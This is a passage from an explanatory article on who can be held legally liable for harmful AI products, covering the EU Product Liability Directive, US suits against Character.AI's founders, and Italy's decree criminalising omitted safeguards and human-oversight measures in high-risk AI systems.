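The test is whether professionals can review the basis of a recommendation, not whether they do. A company could also present an AI-written explanation as the basis, although people in Irons and colleagues' experiment missed far more errors when given such explanations than when given the source.

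### When individuals can be liable

The EU's Product Liability Directive defines a manufacturer as "any natural or legal person" who develops a product, so it covers a self-employed designer who sells a health app under their own name. The directive exempts a manufacturer who proves that they didn't place the product on the market or put it into service. This would normally exempt an employee who draws one screen for a company, because the employer takes those steps.

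In the American chatbot cases, plaintiffs have sued founders and a chief executive, but not ordinary designers. Garcia alleged that Character.AI's founders had personally coded and designed much of its language model and directed the company's conduct, but she conceded that the usual rules didn't give the Florida court authority over them. She argued instead that the company wasn't really separate from its founders and that they had misused its corporate form. This is deliberately hard to prove, because people set up companies partly to limit their personal liability.

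Italy has created the clearest exception. Its Legislative Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September 2026, makes it a crime to omit required technical safeguards or human-oversight measures when designing, training, producing or marketing a high-risk AI system, if the omission endangers life or safety. According to Mondaq, the crime covers both intentional and grossly negligent omissions. The rule is stricter for the people who make a system than for its professional users, who commit the offence only if they intentionally fail to provide the required oversight.

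Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, analysed the draft, which set prison terms of one to five years for an intentional omission that endangered someone's life or physical safety, and two to eight years for one that endangered the public or state security. Gross negligence carried a reduced penalty. She emphasises that the danger must be concrete, so a missing stop button isn't a crime in itself. She also hopes that courts won't interpret gross negligence too broadly, because even diligent people struggle to predict how a complex AI system will behave.

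A designer could in principle commit the offence, since it covers omissions during design. But prosecutors would have to connect the danger to something the designer failed to do. A designer who argued unsuccessfully for an override is a less likely defendant than the manager who removed it. Rinaldini points out that the division of work can also make each person's contribution hard to identify.

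Under Italian law, however, the company can be liable even if nobody identifies the individual offender, so it need not escape liability just because many people contributed to the design (the "problem of many hands"). The fine is 600 to 1,000 "quotas" of €258 to €1,549 each, depending on the case, or about €155,000 to €1.5 million in total. Courts can also bar the company from public contracts or from advertising its products.

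The decree also helps people with civil claims, including some that fall outside the Product Liability Directive. It doesn't make companies liable without fault, but a court can order them to disclose logs and information about human oversight. If a company refuses without justification to hand over documents that the AI Act requires, the court can treat the claimant's allegations as admitted. If the damage results from a breach of the Act, the court presumes the causal link unless the company disproves it. A certificate of conformity with the Act doesn't by itself rule out liability.

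Rinaldini advises companies to define who is responsible for each safeguard and to keep traceable records of decisions and checks. These records could also help an employee prove that they had objected.
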